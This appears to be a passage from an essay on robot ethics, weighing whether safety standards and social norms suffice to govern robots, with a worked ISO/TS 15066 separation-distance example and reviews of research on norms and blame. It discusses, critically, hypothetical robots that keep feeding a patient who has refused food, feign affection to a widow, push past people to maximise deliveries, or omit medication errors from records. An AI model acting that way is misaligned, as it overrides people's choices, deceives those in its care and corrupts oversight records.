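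None of this requires a moral theory. Hospitals already accept certain risks from lifts, trolleys and medicines without agreeing on why those risks are acceptable, and they can do the same for a robot. This supports the practical claim that a code of safety and norms is good enough. But it raises a difficulty for the substantive claim that right conduct is nothing more than safety and norms, because the two overlap. What counts as safe depends partly on what people have come to accept, so someone who thinks a society accepts too many injuries to its cleaners cannot base that criticism on safety in this sense.

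### The standards and the law

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, and new editions of both its parts appeared in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete installation it works in. According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, Part 1 now includes cybersecurity where it affects safety, as well as robots intended to work alongside people. IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, says Part 2 has absorbed ISO/TS 15066, an earlier document on these collaborative robots.

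Most of the robots that interest philosophers fall outside this standard. Part 2 excludes military and police uses, healthcare, household products, and service robots to which the public has access (ISO, 2025). Its requirements also do not cover hazards that arise when the public can reach the machine. The delivery robot in the hospital corridor is therefore not covered, but a robot arm that sorts blood tubes in the hospital's laboratory could be, because ISO does not count laboratory automation as healthcare.

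A separate standard, ISO 13482, has covered personal care robots since 2014, including mobile servants, machines that help people move, and machines that carry them. ISO's robotics committee has since worked on a revision that extends it to service robots more generally. An emergency stop that cuts the power makes an ordinary robot arm harmless, but it makes a two-legged humanoid fall over, possibly onto someone nearby. The committee has begun another standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively.

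Unlike most standards, which are voluntary, the European Union's Machinery Regulation is legally binding. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive. Its safety requirements cover more than injuries. Manufacturers must also consider the psychological stress that people may feel when they share a space with a machine.

### How far a robot arm must keep from a person

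Suppose the laboratory arm has no fence around it. Sensors watch for people, and the arm must stop before anybody who approaches can touch it while it is moving. Engineers call this speed and separation monitoring. ISO/TS 15066 gave a formula in 2016 for the distance at which the arm must begin to stop. In simplified notation, it is:

*S* = *v*(*r* + *s*) + *wr* + *b* + *a*

Here *v* is the person's speed and *w* is the robot's. The robot takes *r* seconds to react and another *s* seconds to stop, and it travels a distance *b* while braking. The last term, *a*, is an allowance for sensor errors and for how far a hand can reach before the sensors detect it.

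Suppose a technician walks straight towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards the technician at 1.0.

| What the distance allows for | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The person keeps walking while the arm reacts and stops | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.3 s) | 0.64 m |
| The arm keeps moving until it reacts | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| The arm brakes | measured on the robot | 0.15 m |
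| Sensor error and the person's reach | added together | 0.30 m |
| Total | | 1.19 m |

If the technician comes within 1.19 metres, the arm must already be stopping.

Engineers can measure a robot arm's reaction time, stopping time and braking distance by running it with a full load. They can also measure the sensors' errors, but someone has to decide whether the allowance should cover 99 per cent of them or 99.99 per cent.

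Walking speed depends on the people near the arm rather than on the arm itself. ISO/TS 15066 lets designers use a person's actual speed if the system measures it, and otherwise has them assume 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk. Someone running at 3 metres per second would need 1.75 metres of separation from the arm, while a patient shuffling at 0.5 metres per second would need 0.75 metres. The standard figure gives slow people more room than they need and runners too little. That is sensible in a laboratory where adults work and nobody runs, but it would be a poor choice for the same arm in a children's ward.

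The laboratory's managers also choose the robot's speed. If they halve it and the arm brakes just as hard, the stopping time falls to 0.15 seconds and the braking distance to about 0.04 metres, which brings the total to 0.79 metres. Technicians can then work closer to the arm without interrupting it, but the arm sorts fewer tubes in an hour. The managers are trading the hospital's output against the staff's room to move, and no standard can set the right balance between them.

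Another method lets the robot touch people but limits how hard it may press. IBF Solutions explains that robots of this kind usually work without fences, so a technician who reaches in may be struck or have a hand clamped. The 2016 document based its limits on tests of 100 healthy adults, which measured when pressure on various parts of the body began to hurt. An elderly patient with thin skin may bruise well below those limits, so a care home that applies them is using healthy adults as the standard for its patients, perhaps without noticing.

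Committees made these decisions about whom to protect, and how far, without settling on a moral theory. The decisions have served factories reasonably well. If all of a robot's good conduct could be decided this way, the practical claim would be easy to defend.

### Is a safe robot an ethical robot?

Scheutz argues for moral competence in robots partly on grounds of safety, and has called building such robots "the only way to minimize human harm". In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) reply that engineers have long made dangerous machines safe without giving them morals. A lift door has a sensor that keeps it from closing on people, and a lawnmower has a guard over its blades. People also restrict where they use dangerous things, for example by keeping chainsaws out of nurseries. The ability to cause harm is not enough to require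 moral reasoning, since kettles can also harm people and do not need it.

They add that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role in it. Corti, an AI system, listens to emergency calls and estimates whether the caller's breathing and speech suggest a heart attack. Lives may depend on the estimate, but a human operator receives it and decides what to do. A therapy dog in a care home needs to be gentle and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics.

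Scheutz's side might answer that robots are becoming too complex for their designers to predict. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would restrict the setting in which such a machine works. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, makes moves that its designers cannot foresee, but this does no harm because it can only play Go. Hospitals restrict the setting in a similar way when they send samples through pneumatic tubes, which never come into contact with patients.

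This is a strong case for leaving moral reasoning out of many robots. But van Wynsberghe and Robbins also argue that ethics covers more than safety, including rights, freedoms and rival conceptions of a good life. They write that "only the most reductionist account of morality would equate it with preventing harm". They therefore want machine ethicists either to explain what makes their machines moral as well as safe, or to stop calling them moral. They also call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. Winfield replied in Poulsen and colleagues that this was premature, since the only such robots were a handful of laboratory prototypes.

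*Can we program or train robots to be good?* (Sharkey, 2017) examines some of those prototypes. In one of Winfield's experiments, a robot intercepted other robots, which stood in for humans, before they reached an area marked as a hole. When two of them approached at once, it sometimes dithered between them. Sharkey thinks "safe" would describe this work better than "ethical". Likewise, she would describe the Andersons' system for patients who refuse medicine as work on patient reminders.

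Her objection also concerns how people treat a robot that is called ethical. They may suppose that it understands them, leave it decisions that it is not competent to make, and forget that the people who built and deployed it remain responsible. These worries are sensible, but the word "safe" can also mislead. ISO/IEC advise against using it as a label because the public tends to take it as a promise that there is no risk. They prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", for example. By the same reasoning, Winfield's machine should be called a "hole-avoidance robot".

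Sharkey also describes an experiment that shows why the two words are not interchangeable. Vanderelst and Winfield had one robot watch a second robot, again standing in for a human, choose between two shells. In one version, the watching robot warned the second robot when it headed for the wrong shell. In another, the watching robot deliberately sent it to the wrong one. Most people would prefer to live with the first version, even though neither put anybody at risk of injury.

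According to Sharkey, a decision needs moral competence when there is no single correct answer and the decision-maker has to understand the social situation. A cash machine paying out the right sum and an autopilot making a smooth landing don't face such decisions. A robot teacher does when it decides which child to punish, and so does a robot bartender when it judges who has had enough. She would keep robots out of these jobs. If she is right, safety rules are enough in far fewer places than the hospital example suggests, because even a bar, where one would expect a few rules and good manners to be enough, requires moral competence. Even with a limit of four drinks per customer, someone has to notice when a customer arrives already drunk.

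### Three gaps in safety

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, accept that a toaster only needs to be safe, but they think some robots need more. A robot that is only safe will avoid pushing people into a river but will not pull them out. Safety is also not enough to determine what a robot should do when it cannot protect everybody, as when a robotic triage nurse does not have enough medicine for all its patients. And a robot designed only for safety might try to make Annie take her tablets, because taking them is the safest option and her right to refuse is not a safety matter. When there is no time to ask a human, or asking would be otherwise inappropriate, Formosa and Ryan would have an artificial moral agent decide.

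They also doubt that designers can always restrict the setting. Robbins later developed this idea under the name "envelopment", using the example of a dishwasher, a robot enclosed in a box so that it cannot hit anyone with a plate. Enveloping a self-driving car would require roads without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan think this could make people less safe overall, because everywhere else they would still depend on human drivers, who may be more dangerous. An animal could also get onto the enclosed roads, or a car could break down in front of another.

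Formosa and Ryan are right that safety leaves these cases open, but that does not mean the robot must reason about them. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas points out in Poulsen and colleagues that a healthcare robot can follow rules of the form "if the facts are *p*, do *x*". Programmers use ethical principles to write such rules, but the robot does not need to contain the principles. One such rule, which Vanderelst and Willems drew from their survey, is that a care robot should never restrain Annie. This rule puts her freedom before her health, so it goes beyond safety, but a simple program could still obey it. The hospital can also decide in advance who gets scarce medicine, or leave that decision to a nurse.

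Rules written in advance fail when something happens that nobody foresaw. Byford worries in the same paper that a robot with only safety features will do nothing in such cases. A slow delivery robot can at least stop and call a nurse, but a car on a motorway cannot simply stop and call for help. The answer to Formosa and Ryan depends on how fast things happen and whether a competent person is nearby, so the case for a written code is clearest for slow machines in well-staffed buildings.

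Other contributors to the paper by Poulsen and colleagues tried to explain what ethics adds to safety, with mixed success. The Andersons argue that the right action can involve harm, using the example of a robot that pushes a child to the ground to keep him from running in front of a car. But the push greatly reduces the child's total risk, so an engineer could recommend it for safety alone.

Winfield describes someone who stops a distracted child from walking into a hole in the pavement. He thinks this act is moral because of the intention behind it. Robots have no intentions, he says, but they embody the intentions of their designers. But the engineer who put the sensor in the lift door also had good intentions, so this argument would make the lift door ethical too.

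Fossa offers a better example. A woman is seriously weakened by illness but her judgement is clear, and a robot gives her food and water. She decides to stop eating and let herself die, but the robot goes on feeding her. By the definitions in ISO/IEC, the robot's conduct is hard to fault, because it has injured nobody and is keeping her alive. Yet many people would regard what it did as a serious wrong.

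Fossa thinks the case also shows that van Wynsberghe and Robbins are confused, because they deny that ethics reduces to safety and then ask only for "safe robots". They could reply that the robot should be safe and the nurses ethical, so a nurse should switch it off. This division of labour is reasonable if a nurse is there and knows what the patient wants. But the nurse would be correcting something other than a safety failure. If the hospital wants the robot to stop without a nurse, the robot's code of conduct needs a rule about refusals.

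Poulsen wants safety to override the limited moral freedom he gives robots. His example is an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user take over the steering but takes it back if the user is about to hit something. This seems right for the wheelchair, since the user loses control only briefly and other people could get hurt. But if feeding the woman counts as protecting her health, the same priority on safety would require Fossa's robot to overrule her for the rest of her life.

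### A companion that feigns affection

Fossa's robot breaks a rule that most hospitals have, since they let competent patients refuse treatment. But a companion robot in a care home could follow every rule of safety and good manners and still trouble people. Suppose it tells a widow every morning that it missed her, and looks sad when she leaves the room. It is soft and slow, so it cannot injure her, and it is not being rude, since people often say such things to each other out of politeness.

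The robot has not missed her. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, call social robots "fundamentally deceptive" because designers give them the outward signs of states they do not have. A robot that holds someone's gaze seems to be paying attention, but it is only tracking a face. The surveys on robot lies dealt mostly with false statements about a task, such as sorting pills, whereas the widow's robot misleads her about what it is.

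Machine ethicists disagree about whether this is wrong. In Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons say it is wrong to fool vulnerable people, including the very young and the elderly, into thinking that a robot has feelings for them. Rosas thinks that a care robot may imitate feelings, and that this is not deception if the robot really follows ethical principles. He contrasts such a robot with a person who fakes friendliness to hide an intention to do harm. That person is worse than the companion robot, but this does not show that the robot does nothing wrong. The widow may care whether anyone missed her, and a robot can follow ethical principles without having missed her.

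Formosa and Ryan compare the robot to an actor who pretends to be in love on stage without deceiving anybody. They see no moral problem if people know "at some level" that it is pretence. They make an exception for young children, who may not be able to tell the difference, and recommend parental supervision or limits on use.

That answer works only if understanding a robot helps people resist its influence. Berzuk and colleagues examine this using informed consent, the principle in law and medicine that a person must understand what they are agreeing to and be able to choose freely. They suspect that even people who fully understand a social robot may be unable to resist it. Humans respond to faces and lifelike movement from infancy, and adults attribute emotions even to abstract shapes moving on a screen.

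They cite some odd experiments. One robot got people to help it for nearly 30 per cent longer by using a script that drew on their cultural background. Another persuaded people to disclose intimate information by first telling them "secrets". People have also followed a robot's guidance to pour orange juice over a plant and to take a wrong turn during an evacuation scenario. The wrong turn is a safety problem in the ordinary sense, and a designer would have to deal with it whatever anyone thinks about deception.

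These studies show that robots can influence people, but not that people are unable to refuse them. Berzuk and colleagues base their claim about informed people largely on a comparison with film and television characters, to whom viewers become attached while knowing that the characters do not exist. Formosa and Ryan use much the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. Both can be right about the psychology, since a person can be moved by something they know is a pretence. They disagree about whether being moved in this way is bad for the person.

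In a theatre it usually isn't, but the play ends and the actor goes home. A companion robot may stay for years, and its manufacturer can alter it. In 2023 the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, stopped it from having erotic conversations. Users were so distressed that the company posted information about suicide prevention, and it later restored the feature for people whose "relationships" predated the change. Replika has no body and its users almost certainly knew it was software, so the case is better evidence than the orange juice that such knowledge does not prevent attachment. It also suggests that the harm may come from ending the pretence rather than from the pretence itself, so a care home would need to consider what happens when the robot breaks down or the contract runs out.

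The exception for children also applies to more people than Formosa and Ryan allow. A resident with dementia may understand in the morning that the robot has no feelings and forget it by lunch. Parents can supervise a child, but the robot may be in the care home because there are too few people to keep the resident company. Once she forgets, the condition that makes the robot's acting innocent no longer holds, and she is one of the people companies build these robots for.

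Still, the robot may do her good. Berzuk and colleagues discuss a case study in which a boy with autism spent about 15 minutes with a small humanoid robot and made more eye contact with it than with his teacher. The researchers were pleased but worried that such children might become permanently attached to robots or prefer them to people. One session with one child is not enough to show which outcome is more likely. If the widow is happier, sleeps better and talks more to the other residents, those who still object must think that deceiving her is wrong even when it does not harm her.

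### Making "safety" cover more

A defender of safety could treat all this as a matter of safety by counting psychological and social damage as harm, as several documents do. One is BS 8611, the British Standards Institution's guide to the ethical design of robots, published in 2016 and revised in 2023. It applies the engineers' method to *ethical harm*, meaning anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being. An *ethical hazard* is a potential source of such harm, and the guide's examples include deception, loss of trust and addiction to a robot. Designers should identify these hazards and reduce the risks, as they would with a physical hazard like a sharp edge.

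The design framework *Humanoid Factors* puts dignity under safety, along with psychological harm, social disruption and the erosion of trust. Under fairness, it adds that a humanoid should not present itself deceptively or unduly replace human care in vulnerable settings. In *Robots and AI are not one moral category*, Küçükuncular (2026) groups bodily injury with unwanted touch, dependency and deception through social cues, because all of them can arise from a robot's physical presence. A person may find it harder to refuse a machine standing in the doorway than one on a screen. Some tests also extend safety to harms that depend on what an object or action means in context, such as serving peanuts to someone with an allergy.

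Part of this extension is unobjectionable. If a robot comes up behind patients and frightens them, they can say so, and researchers can measure their stress. People may disagree about how much fright is tolerable, just as they disagree about how much bruising is. The European rule on psychological stress covers no more than this kind of harm, and a hospital could comply by making the robot approach from the front and slow down.

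Dignity and deception are more difficult because people disagree about whether there is any harm to measure. Everyone agrees that a broken hip is bad for the widow, but her son may think the robot's affection comforts her while her daughter finds it degrading. A longer study of her sleep and mood won't settle their disagreement. An engineer who has to multiply probability by severity can estimate how likely she is to believe the robot, but can't estimate the severity without already knowing how bad it is to hold a pleasant false belief about being loved.

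In *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots*, Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 248 publications on social robots in the care of older people and sorted the findings into hazards and opportunities. The hazards include deceiving people about personal bonds that do not exist, and the opportunities include improving their well-being. The same robot can do both at once. Unlike engineers, the researchers define an ethical hazard as a case in which a robot's use violates one of five principles, which are the four familiar from medical ethics and a requirement that people be able to understand the system. Finding hazards therefore requires a prior moral judgement about what the principles demand. The researchers do not weigh the hazards against the opportunities, because they know of no accepted method for doing so.

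The wider the definition of safety, the less it supports the argument that safety can stand in for moral theory. If "harm" includes every way of wronging a person, then a perfectly safe robot is an ethical one, but only because the word now covers everything that people were arguing about. The narrow definition, however, leaves out Fossa's patient. A designer can still have good reasons to use the wide one. A company that would ignore a lecture on deception may take deception seriously as a line in its risk assessment, where someone has to write down a decision about it and sign the form.

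A care home's code might forbid the widow's robot to say, unprompted, that it misses or loves anyone, and require it to answer truthfully if a resident asks whether it has feelings. The robot could still smile. Staff could accept these rules for different reasons, but they would need to write them into the code as rules about honesty rather than safety, because a resident who wrongly believes that a robot loves her may still be safe.

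## Social norms and the argument from trust

The ban on the robot telling the widow that it loves her could still fall under the code's other half, social norms, if people in the care home expect robots not to say such things. The norm among humans seems to allow such statements, since a neighbour who says "I missed you" out of politeness offends nobody. So it matters what a social norm is and whose expectations create it. Writers on robots use the term for anything from manners in a corridor to the prohibition of murder.

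### What makes a rule a social norm

In *The Rules We Live By* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines social norms by what people prefer and expect. Imagine a hospital where porters collect wheelchairs from a rack at the main entrance. Walking an empty chair back takes five minutes, so each porter would rather leave it on the ward, but if they all did that, nobody could find one. Bicchieri says that social norms deal with situations like this, in which people's interests conflict but everyone can gain if they cooperate. A rule *R* for situations of type *S* is a social norm in a population *P* if a large enough part of *P* meets two conditions:

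1. They know that *R* exists and applies in *S*.
2. They prefer to follow *R* in *S*, on condition that they believe (a) that enough people in *P* follow it and (b) that enough people in *P* expect them to follow it.

Here *P* is the porters, *S* is the situation where a porter has finished with a wheelchair, and *R* is the rule "take it back to the rack". Some porters will return the chair simply because they think their colleagues' expectation is reasonable. Others also need to believe that their colleagues might reward or punish them, even if only through gossip.

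On this definition, a norm can exist while nobody follows it. For example, a hospital still has a norm of returning wheelchairs to the rack if every porter would return them provided the others did, but none do because each believes the others have stopped.

The definition separates social norms from several other kinds of rule. A good test is to ask what would happen if everyone else stopped.

| Kind of rule | Hospital example | If everyone else stopped |
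|---|---|---|
| Habit | Night nurses wear cardigans because the ward is cold | A nurse who felt cold would still wear one |
| Convention | People keep to the left in corridors | Keeping left would have no point |
| Social norm | Porters return wheelchairs to the rack | Most porters would stop too |
| Law | Only authorised staff may open the controlled-drugs cupboard | The law would still apply, and courts could still enforce it |
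| Moral norm | Staff do not hit patients who insult them | A decent nurse would still not do it |

Conventions are the easiest rules to confuse with social norms because both depend on what other people do, but following a convention requires no sacrifice. Someone who walks on the wrong side of the corridor mostly inconveniences himself, whereas a porter who abandons a wheelchair saves himself five minutes and inconveniences his colleagues. Several rules in a delivery robot's code are conventions, such as keeping left and letting people out of the lift before entering. They are also the easiest rules to copy from humans, since hardly anyone minds which side of the corridor the hospital chooses.

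The line between social and moral norms is less clear. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, suggests distinguishing them by the excuses people accept for breaking them. "Nobody else pays" is a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues, but few people would accept "all my fellow soldiers did it" from a man who had murdered prisoners. She grants that the sharpness of the distinction is open to dispute. In her earlier chapter, the distinction depends on people's attitude to a rule, so two porters could both return their wheelchairs, one because the others do and the other because he thinks it would be wrong not to.

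A robot programmed always to return wheelchairs behaves like the second porter. It has no preference that depends on what the others do, so strictly speaking it obeys the rule without following a social norm. That is harmless with wheelchairs, but a designer must decide whether the robot should keep following a rule that everyone else has dropped.

### Why cooperation needs norms

In *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, Kuipers (2018) argues that robots should follow social norms because cooperation requires trust. A society depends on what its members produce, and they produce far more together than alone. But cooperation makes people vulnerable, because a partner can take the benefits and leave them with the burdens. So they will cooperate only if they trust each other, which for Kuipers means accepting that vulnerability because they expect the other person to behave well. Social norms make this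 expectation reasonable even between strangers, who can rely on each other to keep promises and stop at red lights without negotiating first. Robots are beginning to take part in society as drivers and carers, so designers must make them follow its norms and earn people's trust, or society will shut them out.

In Kuipers's account, a society needs cooperation, and morality is one means of getting people to behave in a trustworthy way. This reverses the usual view, in which morality is the foundation and good behaviour earns trust.

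He illustrates the problem with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard example from game theory. Police separate two prisoners and offer each the same deal. Each can cooperate with the other by staying silent, or testify against him. The payoffs are years in jail, written as losses, with the prisoner's own payoff listed first.

| | Your partner stays silent | Your partner testifies |
|---|---|---|
| You stay silent | −1, −1 | −4, 0 |
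| You testify | 0, −4 | −3, −3 |

If your partner stays silent, testifying gets you 0 instead of −1. If he testifies, testifying gets you −3 instead of −4. Testifying is better for you whatever he does, and the same is true for him, so two prisoners who each look after themselves will both testify. Neither could then do better by changing only his own choice, which makes this outcome a *Nash equilibrium*. They serve six years in total, the worst total in the table, but would have served two if both had stayed silent.

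Bicchieri explains how a norm of cooperation changes such a game. Suppose each prisoner would feel as bad about betraying a silent partner as about two extra years in jail. Betrayal is now worth −2, worse than the −1 for silence. But the norm is conditional, so neither would feel bad about testifying against someone who also testifies, and in that case testifying (−3) is still better than staying silent (−4). The game now has two stable outcomes, one in which both stay silent and one in which both testify.

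Which outcome they reach depends on trust. Let *p* be the probability that your partner stays silent. On average, silence is worth −*p* − 4(1 − *p*) to you and testifying is worth −2*p* − 3(1 − *p*), so silence is better if *p* is more than a half. If betrayal felt as bad as four years in jail, *p* would only have to exceed a quarter. People who take a norm seriously therefore need less trust in each other to cooperate, but they still need some.

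The same reasoning applies to the porters, although there are more of them. If the hospital buys ten robots that leave wheelchairs wherever they finish using them, the porters will find fewer chairs on the rack and will be less confident that others return them. The least committed porters will stop returning chairs, which gives the rest a reason to stop too. Ten robots that always return the chairs would have the opposite effect. The example seems to me too small to support conclusions about the fate of society, but it shows how a badly behaved robot could damage cooperation among the people around it, as well as their cooperation with the robot.

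Kuipers worries most about robots that maximise a simple measure of their own success. A delivery robot that maximises only deliveries per hour could learn that people step back from the lift whenever it rolls forward, and would then always roll forward. Its designers could in principle give it a goal that includes the welfare of others, but Kuipers thinks such goals are difficult to implement.

The last step of Kuipers's argument is the weakest, because people often accept machines that have not earned their trust. He cites an experiment in which people trusted a robot in an emergency despite evidence that it was malfunctioning. Cars took over city streets a century ago even though drivers did not adopt the norms of pedestrians, who had to learn new ones. A better reason to make robots follow norms is that people will make themselves vulnerable to robots whether or not the robots have earned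 their trust. Unlike human newcomers, many robots may also run the same software. Kuipers expects people to learn to trust self-driving cars quickly, since each car's behaviour is evidence about all the others, but one car's bad behaviour would also be evidence against the whole fleet.

### Morality counted among the norms

Kuipers defines social norms to include morality, ethics and convention, some of which a society also enforces as law. Everything in the table of hospital rules except the cardigans would count as a social norm. So when he concludes that robots must follow social norms, he means that they must be moral as well as polite.

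This makes his argument hard to use in support of the substantive claim that right conduct for a robot is nothing more than safety and conformity to social norms. If norms are customs like returning wheelchairs, the claim is strong, but the argument from trust doesn't establish it. Counting morality among the norms makes the claim easy to defend, because it then leaves nothing out, but a designer still has to find out what morality requires.

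Kuipers thinks that none of the three main families of moral theory can guide a robot alone, and he gives each a role. Suppose the delivery robot comes up behind a patient on crutches. It has no time to calculate consequences, so it looks for similar cases in its memory, as virtue ethics suggests, and for rules that apply, as deontology suggests. Afterwards it evaluates the result, as utilitarianism suggests. If the patient was startled and nearly fell, the robot stores the episode as a bad one, and it can derive a new rule about overtaking from many such episodes.

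The designer of this robot does not have to decide which ethical theory is true. In that respect, the design fits the practical claim that a code can be good enough even if the theory is unsettled. But something still has to determine whether each episode counts as good or bad. Local custom is often enough, except when people are arguing about the custom itself.

### Trust at other people's expense

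In *Trust and Cooperation*, Kuipers calls the two prisoners "partners in crime". If they trust each other and keep quiet, they serve two years between them instead of six, which is good for them but bad for whoever they robbed. "Never talk to the police" can be a social norm among criminals by Bicchieri's definition. It makes them trustworthy to each other and helps them cooperate.

Respectable groups can do the same. Bicchieri observes that norms sometimes help one group exclude another and keep vital resources for itself. Suppose the nurses on a ward never report each other's small medication errors. Each relies on the others to keep quiet, and the ward is a friendly place to work. The hospital then brings in a robot that records every dose. If the robot is supposed to earn the nurses' trust by following their norms, it should leave the errors out of the record.

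Kuipers has a good reply to this case. The patients also belong to the hospital and have entrusted themselves to the nurses, so a norm that exploits their vulnerability undermines the trust the hospital depends on. He recognises that people belong to many overlapping societies, which may each have their own ethics, and he leaves the individual to decide which ethics applies. The robot's designer could prioritise the hospital over the ward because the hospital has more cooperation to lose.

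That reply does not help people whose cooperation nobody needs. Suppose homeless people shelter in the hospital's waiting room on wet nights, and the staff and patients all expect the security guard to turn them out. A security robot that did the same would keep the trust of everyone the hospital needs in order to run. Anyone who thinks the robot should let them stay has to appeal to the homeless people's own interests, whether or not the hospital gains anything. Kuipers can accept this because he denies that supporting trust and cooperation is the only function of ethics, but a designer who relied on the argument from trust alone could not.

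### What a robot needs in order to follow norms

Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts, treat norms as only one element of a robot's moral competence. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) describes norms as the keystone, because they guide how the robot thinks, acts and speaks.

Suppose a robot brings lunch to a patient who has fallen asleep. One of its norms might be not to wake patients without a reason. The ability to judge could let it recognise that a porter who switched on the lights broke this norm. The ability to choose would let it leave the tray quietly, and the ability to explain could let it tell the nurse why the food is cold. The robot can do these things only if it has the right norm.

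In a podcast interview, *37. Social robots with Bertram Malle*, Byford and Malle (2019) discuss where a robot would get its norms. Malle points out that classrooms, homes and hospitals have different norms, and that these govern what people expect from one minute to the next. If a classroom robot is too permissive, children may provoke it to see what they can get away with, or even damage it. If it disciplines them too harshly, it breaks a norm itself. A robot that tells a story for five minutes and leaves has a much easier job than one that stays in the room all day.

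Malle doubts that programmers can write down everything such a robot needs in advance. He also thinks it dangerous to put a powerful learning machine with no norms into a new setting and hope it picks them up. He would have the robot start with some norms and improve through correction, as people do when they move to another country. But it would have to learn from the right people, and someone has to decide who they are. A hospital would want its robot to listen to a ward sister who scolds it for blocking a door, but not to a visitor who tells it to hurry up and ignore the queue.

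Bicchieri's work suggests why correction matters so much. A robot that only watches people will miss many prohibitions, such as the one against staring, because it never sees the behaviour that a successful prohibition prevents. The behaviour it does see can also mislead it. Bicchieri describes the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull studied. They mended their roofs at night so that nobody could offer to help, because anyone who accepted help would have to return the favour. An observer who didn't know this norm might wrongly conclude that the Ik preferred to work at night.

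### Whether people apply the same norms to robots

Bicchieri defines a norm relative to a population, so a norm among porters need not extend to the robots that work beside them. To learn what people expect of a robot, researchers have to ask them, as Malle has done in a series of experiments.

The first two studies, published in 2015, took place online with 316 participants in total. Participants read about a runaway train in a mine, where either a repairman or a repair robot could let the train kill four miners or divert it so that it killed one. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* reviews the results. People found diverting the train more permissible for the robot than for the human, and far fewer thought it was wrong for the robot to do so. They blamed the human considerably more for diverting the train than for doing nothing, but blamed the robot almost as much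 for doing nothing as for diverting it.

Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, reported three further studies of the same choice. This time people blamed robots more for doing nothing and humans more for acting. The difference appeared when the picture showed a mechanical-looking robot, but not a humanlike one. If that result holds outside the mine scenario, giving a hospital robot a humanlike face may change what people think it ought to do.

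The pattern also appears outside the United States. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) reports two experiments in which both Japanese and American participants put more blame on robots that failed to intervene. However, an earlier study by Komatsu found no difference between humans and robots when people judged whether the choice was wrong.

Other researchers have found smaller differences or none. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), participants judged a human, a company or a robot whose action did or did not cause harm, with or without its knowledge. They rated the action almost equally wrong for all three, but generally blamed the robot somewhat less. Oddly, they blamed it less when harm occurred than when it did not. In three studies, *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that blame depended on whether an agent had broken a norm, not on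 whether it was human or machine. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* concludes that the evidence is mixed and seems to depend strongly on context.

Separating norms from blame resolves some of the disagreement. People may think that a human and a robot should do the same thing but blame them differently when they fail, perhaps because they accept excuses from only one of them. *I Need Your Advice...* interprets Malle's research in roughly this way, as showing similar norms for humans and robots but different amounts of blame under some conditions. A designer writing a code of conduct mainly needs to know the norms, while differences in blame matter more to whoever has to answer complaints.

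But the norms themselves sometimes differ for humans and robots. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes research in which people accepted a decision to medicate a hospital patient by force when a human made it, but not when a machine did, even though the circumstances and results were identical. They allowed both human and robot nurses to disobey orders that might violate a patient's autonomy. If the programmers of Annie's care robot let it make the decisions that people accept from a human, they would give it a power that people do not want it to have.

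People do not always want robots to save the greatest number, so designers cannot fix this by assuming that they do. The same paper reports a sea rescue case in which two drunk people have caused an accident that also endangers an innocent person. People disapproved when a robot saved the two who were to blame, but they accepted either choice from a human lifeguard. They expected the robot in the mine to save the most lives, but they expected this one to consider who deserved rescue.

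These findings and the board-game surveys make it unsafe to copy human norms wholesale, but they do not rule out a code based on norms. In Bicchieri's terms, the relevant expectations are those people have of the robot. A care home could ask its residents whether a robot may say that it missed them, instead of inferring the answer from what neighbours say to each other. Most of the experiments also concern emergencies in which someone must die. Kuipers considers such dilemmas extremely rare and would rather designers studied near misses and everyday courtesy, where people's expectations of robots may be quite different.

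### Recognising a norm when it applies

A robot with a suitable list of norms still has to recognize which ones apply to the scene in front of it. *EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models that process both images and text can do this, using 1,853 multiple-choice questions about 1,077 first-person video clips of everyday activities. For each question, a model had to choose the most appropriate of five actions and the best justification for it, then identify all the actions that would be sensible. In one clip, a hiker's companion is stuck in the mud, and the best choice is to get to dry ground first instead of stepping straight in or walking away.

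The researchers sorted the norms into seven categories: safety, privacy, personal space, politeness, cooperation, coordination, and making one's intentions clear. They deliberately chose situations where these conflict.

People chose both the right action and the right justification 92.4 per cent of the time. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so 53.7 per cent of the time, and always giving the same answer would have scored 25.3 per cent. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap is a poor guide to what current models can do. More than 70 per cent of the errors came from faulty reasoning about norms, and fewer than 25 per cent from misreading the video. Among the models whose errors the researchers analysed, ranking the norms wrongly accounted for a larger share of the stronger model's mistakes, and for a still larger share of people's.

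When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was given the five most relevant solved questions as examples, its score on unseen questions rose from 39.8 to 49.2 per cent. On 11 questions about videos of robot assistants, its correct answers rose from one to five, while people got eight right. Eleven questions are too few to establish much, but the improvement fits Malle's view that robots should learn from particular cases as well as from rules.

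The human score also needs careful interpretation. AI models drafted the answers, two people checked each one, and the researchers settled any disagreements. This process produced questions with clear answers, which everyday situations don't always have. All the annotators were from the United States, and Rezaei and colleagues warn that the norms may not apply elsewhere. They intend the test to measure whether models understand norms, not to dictate what the norms should be.

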